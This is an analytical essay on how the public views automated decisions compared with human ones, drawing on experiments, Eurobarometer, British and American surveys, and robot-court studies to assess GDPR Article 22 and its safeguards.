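People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes work by Malle and colleagues in which participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference. Someone can think a machine made the right choice and still think a human should have made it.

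### When people prefer the machine

Most of these participants judged decisions about somebody else, but Article 22 protects the person a decision affects, who may see the matter differently. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment, participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would make a redistribution decision that affected them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and fear of human bias did not explain their choice.

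The same participants nevertheless gave higher ratings to decisions made by humans. Their ratings depended mainly on what they gained and on their own ideas of fairness. Likewise, a loan applicant might choose a bank's program because it answers instantly, then resent its refusal more than a loan officer's.

People also judge automated decisions in general differently from particular ones. In a survey experiment with a national sample of 958 people, most were concerned about the risks of automated decisions for society. But when the researchers described specific decisions in the media, health and justice, participants often rated the AI at least as highly as human experts. A poll only about AI in general may therefore overstate how many people would object to a particular decision.

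One experiment on loans comes close to testing whether the objection to automated decisions fades when a human applies the same formula. Participants saw identical assessments of how likely borrowers were to repay, attributed either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. They consistently rated the model's assessments as less fair. Errors in the assessments cannot explain this difference, because the assessments were the same. Participants also found the model's assessments harder to interpret, so some of the objection may have been to opacity.

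These results are hard to reconcile completely. Participants in *Ruled by robots* may have seen redistribution as a calculation, which they were happy to leave to a program, and parole or surgery as a matter of judgment. The French commission of 1975 made a similar distinction. But that does not explain the survey of 958 people, who often rated the AI well on decisions in the justice system too. The experiments show that the aversion exists and is often strong, but not that people feel it about every important decision.

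### What representative surveys have found

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers, so their answers cannot show how common the aversion is in a whole country. Representative surveys can measure this, although their questions are usually cruder.

In April and May 2024, Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, asked some 26,000 people how important they considered various rules on digital technology at work. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 74% considered "prohibiting fully automated decision-making processes" important and 19% did not. The European Trade Union Confederation cited the figure in *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive* as evidence that the public wants new legislation. But 72% to 82% also considered each of the other four rules important, including those on privacy and on consulting workers, so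 many respondents may have approved of anything that protects employees.

Another question in the survey helps to separate moral aversion from doubts about accuracy. Eurobarometer reports that 53% of respondents agreed that robots and AI can make accurate decisions in the workplace, and 38% disagreed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% (74% + 53% − 100%) must have believed that machines can decide accurately and still thought it important to prohibit fully automated decisions. Moral aversion would explain this combination, but so would a fear of unemployment. Euronews (2025) reports that 66% of respondents were afraid that AI and robots would eliminate jobs.

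In autumn 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports that 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The researchers also told participants that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than humans, but that their decisions may not always be explainable. They then offered several views on how to weigh accuracy against explanation.

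Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 37% thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Because the question presented greater accuracy as an aim of these systems, the 37% is a better measure of moral aversion than general discomfort is. It is still imperfect because the answer combined a human decision with an explanation, and some people may have wanted a human only for the explanation. The human-only answer was the most popular among people aged 55 and over, while those under 35 most often chose the milder view that an explanation should sometimes take priority over accuracy.

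Americans are even more sceptical when asked about AI making decisions with no human involved. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Article 22 covers these kinds of decision. The United States has no such general right, so on this point European law seems to match American opinion better than American law does.

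### Whether objections rise with the stakes

If the public shares Article 22's threshold of significant effects, people should mind automation less when little depends on the result. The 2024 European survey partly supports this. It asked how positively or negatively people viewed the use of digital technologies, including AI, for different purposes at work.

| Purpose | Positive view |
|---|---|
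| Improving workers' safety | 67% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% |
| Gathering more information on job applicants | 43% |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% |
| Assessing performance | 36% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% |
| Automatically dismissing workers | 16% |

People were three times as likely to approve of software that assigns tasks as of software that dismisses workers. The Platform Work Directive similarly distinguishes assigning rides from closing accounts. But attitudes differ between countries. In Poland, 33% approved of automatic dismissal, about twice the EU average.

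But the size of the consequences does not explain the whole ranking. Monitoring was less popular than selecting applicants, although a company can monitor its staff without deciding anything about them. People who dislike surveillance would object to monitoring even if a human manager did it.

The British survey fits the threshold less well. Participants saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, recognises faces for the police, or predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Yet a missed cancer or a false arrest can be far more serious than losing a job. Perhaps participants imagined a doctor or police officer using these systems rather than a machine deciding alone. That would also explain why the British are fairly positive about loan predictions while Americans overwhelmingly reject automated final decisions on loans.

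People's attitudes also depend on what the system is for. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between two possible uses of AI, and the use itself generally influenced them more than its risks or benefits. They were especially positive about using AI to identify people who need financial support. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, however, 59% were concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Both uses affect who receives money, but assessing eligibility can mean turning people away rather than finding people to help.

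Article 22 does not distinguish harmful decisions from favourable ones, since both can have significant effects. California's health insurance rule restricts only refusals. Narrower laws that reserve only harmful decisions for humans may therefore fit public attitudes better than Article 22.

Some objections to AI have little to do with the legal threshold in Article 22. *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (Axios, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 66% of Americans thought AI should not judge whether two people could fall in love, while 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about how to govern the country. By contrast, 70% wanted AI to help detect financial crime, even though detection can lead to a frozen account or a prosecution. A dating app's prediction will rarely meet the Article 22 threshold, but many people evidently consider love too personal for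 a machine to assess.

### What a human signature changes

Experiments with hypothetical courts suggest that the public is much easier to satisfy than European regulators, who do not accept a person's signature as proof that a person made the decision.

Some people object to robot judges because they think having one's day in court means being heard by another person. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested in two experiments whether ordinary people share this intuition. They found a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people perceived proceedings before an AI judge as less fair. In some circumstances, however, people considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. They concluded that the public may not believe human judges are fairer than any machine could be.

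Later experiments added a judge who consults a program but makes the final decision. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges, both in the procedure and in the treatment of the people involved. People rated decisions made by a human and an AI together as about as fair as human ones.

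The largest of these studies also varied how carefully the judge reviewed the case. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to assess decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They randomly assigned each participant to a human court, a robot court or a mixed one, according to a seminar announcement by the Dutch law journal NJB (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*). Where there was a human judge, some participants read that the judge reviewed the case thoroughly and others that the review was brief.

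Adding a judge closed the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. Chen and colleagues warn that organisations could exploit this through "human-washing", using nominal human oversight to make a flawed program seem legitimate. A bank could reassure customers by having an employee glance at each refusal, but the refusals would still be solely automated under the regulators' test.

One interpretation is that people mainly want a human to hold formal authority and care little about what she does with it, in which case the law's strict test demands more than the public does. However, no participant compared a careful judge with a hasty one. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, a higher success rate made no measurable difference when people rated one decision-maker alone, but it changed most people's choice when they saw two side by side. Given a choice between ten seconds of a judge's attention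 and ten minutes, participants might well prefer ten minutes. The actual participants may also have assumed that a judge who looked only briefly would still notice anything wrong, though the field studies of bail give little support to that assumption.

The signature closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who distrust the courts are less reassured by a judge's involvement. The British survey found a similar division over police use of face recognition, with 57% of Black people concerned about it compared with 39% of the whole population.

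### Machine advice and the word "solely"

The word "solely" leaves machine advice outside Article 22, and public acceptance of such advice depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Bigman and Gray had 100 people choose who should decide on the child's surgery. Sixty-four chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only four chose the computer. On these figures, the word "solely" fits most people's preferences, since they wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice.

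In the American survey that Rutgers reports, however, between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, thought that AI should not be used at all for hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Article 22 is too narrow for these people, because it still allows a recruiter to consult an AI ranking before rejecting someone. Colorado's wider law comes closer to their view, but it gives them no right to prevent the use of AI.

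An older Pew survey suggests that more Americans object to AI making hiring decisions than to its involvement in hiring, though many object to both. According to TechSpot's *Pew research articles*, almost two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring, and even more opposed letting AI make the final decision.

Part of the conflict may come from what people imagine when they answer. Participants in the surgery study knew that the computer would advise a doctor, who might use its calculations to save a child. A survey question about AI in hiring does not specify who would use it, how, or whether it would help anyone. Survey respondents can also reject AI without giving anything up, whereas participants who chose the doctor alone gave up advice that might have helped the patient.

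People may also underestimate how much advice would influence them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral judgments after an AI gave them recommendations. Recommendations with reasons swayed them about as much as pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. The study needs repeating with a larger and more diverse sample. If the finding holds up, an official may be swayed by a program's well-argued recommendation and still feel that the opinion is her own, and Article 22 would probably treat the decision as hers.

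### Consent, reasons and appeals

Article 22 lets people waive the right by explicit consent, but most of the experiments cannot show whether the public accepts such a waiver. In Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, for example, no one is able to consent. A better test would describe the same loan refusal to two groups and tell only one of them that the applicant had turned down the offer of a human decision.

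A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*, provides some indirect evidence. Many Americans thought they had little or no say over whether doctors use AI in their healthcare, and wanted more. This supports giving people a choice, but it doesn't show whether they would accept or refuse AI.

In *Ruled by robots*, more than 60% of participants who could choose preferred the algorithm, and the rest preferred a human. Letting each person decide would have satisfied both groups, while banning either kind of decision-maker would have frustrated one. The consent exception fits this result well, provided that a human alternative is really available, but the contract exception does not, because it gives the customer no such choice.

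The safeguards in Article 22(3) are popular. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same about information on how a system had reached a decision about them. 72% wanted laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. Respondents could pick several answers from a list, so the figures don't show how they would rank these protections, or whether a right to appeal would make the 63% who were uncomfortable with AI decisions fully comfortable.

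Automated decisions also seem fairer when people receive reasons specific to their own case. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, researchers described automated decisions about where to settle refugees, who gets a daycare place and whom a university admits. Participants saw human decisions as fairer in all three settings, but sufficiently individualised reasons increased the perceived fairness of the process. The right to an explanation that the CJEU upheld in 2025 therefore addresses a concern people have. But an explanation that makes a decision seem fairer does not necessarily make it correct, and neither does a brief human review.

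The most common worry about AI that predicts loan repayment, selected by 59% of British respondents, was that it would not account for differences between individuals. Many also worried that people would rely too much on the technology instead of professional judgment (57%) or worried about transparency (54%). Yet 44% thought such systems were less likely than people to discriminate. These answers suggest that some of the apparent objection to machines is an objection to statistical judgment.

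### How many people know of the right and use it

In March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply, pollsters asked 27,524 Europeans about six of its rights. They described Article 22 as "the right to have a say when decisions are automated", with an algorithm deciding on a loan as the example. According to Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), this right was the least known and least used of the six. The last column below shows the share who had used each right divided by the share who had heard of it.

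| Right | Had heard of it | Had used it | Users among those aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access one's data | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| Correct wrong data | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Object to direct marketing | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Have data deleted | 57% | 13% | 23% |
| Move data to another provider | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Have a say when decisions are automated | 41% | 8% | 20% |

Even the 8% is probably far too high. It would mean that more than 30 million adults in the EU had used the right, yet courts and regulators had decided only a handful of cases about it by then. The pollsters' description was also much broader than Article 22, so respondents may have counted any complaint about a computer's decision, or even a phone call to ask a bank why it had refused a card.

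The figures are also old. Since then, the SCHUFA judgment and the fine against Uber have publicized the right more widely, and more people have direct experience of AI. The survey is still a reason to doubt that Europeans were demanding the right when it took effect, since most had never heard of it.

People may object to automated decisions and still rarely use these rights. They can ask for a human only if they know that a program made the decision, and few people know where programs are used. In the British survey of 2024, only 24% had heard of AI that predicts loan repayment and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars.

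A refused loan applicant may also find it easier to try another bank, because contesting the refusal takes effort and may fail. Objecting to marketing, by contrast, usually takes one click and works at once, which may be why it is the most used of the six rights. Low awareness and low use are practical arguments for the CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition.

### How wording, experience and the law affect the answers

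*Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a European Commission press release, states that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. The trade unions used the same survey to argue that the public wants fully automated decisions prohibited. The Commission seems to have relied on the 53% who agreed that machines can make accurate decisions, but in that question respondents were not asked whether machines should make them. Someone can believe that a program would choose the right employee to dismiss and still think that a manager should do it. Neither press release settles whether Europeans want Article 22.

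Most of the evidence is also hypothetical. A participant who reads about parole for two minutes has nothing to lose and cannot know how she would feel as the prisoner. Many of the Americans who would rather not apply to an employer that uses AI would probably apply anyway if they needed the job. The participants in *Ruled by robots* had a personal interest in the outcome, so their preference for the algorithm is better evidence of how people behave, but dividing money is very different from deciding on prison or surgery.

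Familiarity might reduce the aversion. In one set of experiments, people were more willing to let computers make moral decisions if they had already encountered computers doing that kind of task, and simulating that experience also shifted preferences. On that evidence, the public might gradually accept automated loan decisions as banks make more of them.

National trends so far show the opposite. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Over the same period, AI became an everyday tool. An earlier Pew survey, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots, while 40% expected AI to harm society. In Britain, concern about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59% in two years. Using a chatbot to write an email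 differs from having a program refuse a benefit, so people can easily get used to one while growing more worried about the other.

The law may also have taught some Europeans to expect a human to make the decision, but this can hardly be the main explanation. Most Europeans surveyed in 2019 had not heard of the right, and Americans reject unsupervised decisions on loans and jobs without having a general right against them. A survey could test the idea by comparing Europeans who know of Article 22 with those who don't, but it would have to account for the possibility that people who already dislike automated decisions are more likely to learn of the right.
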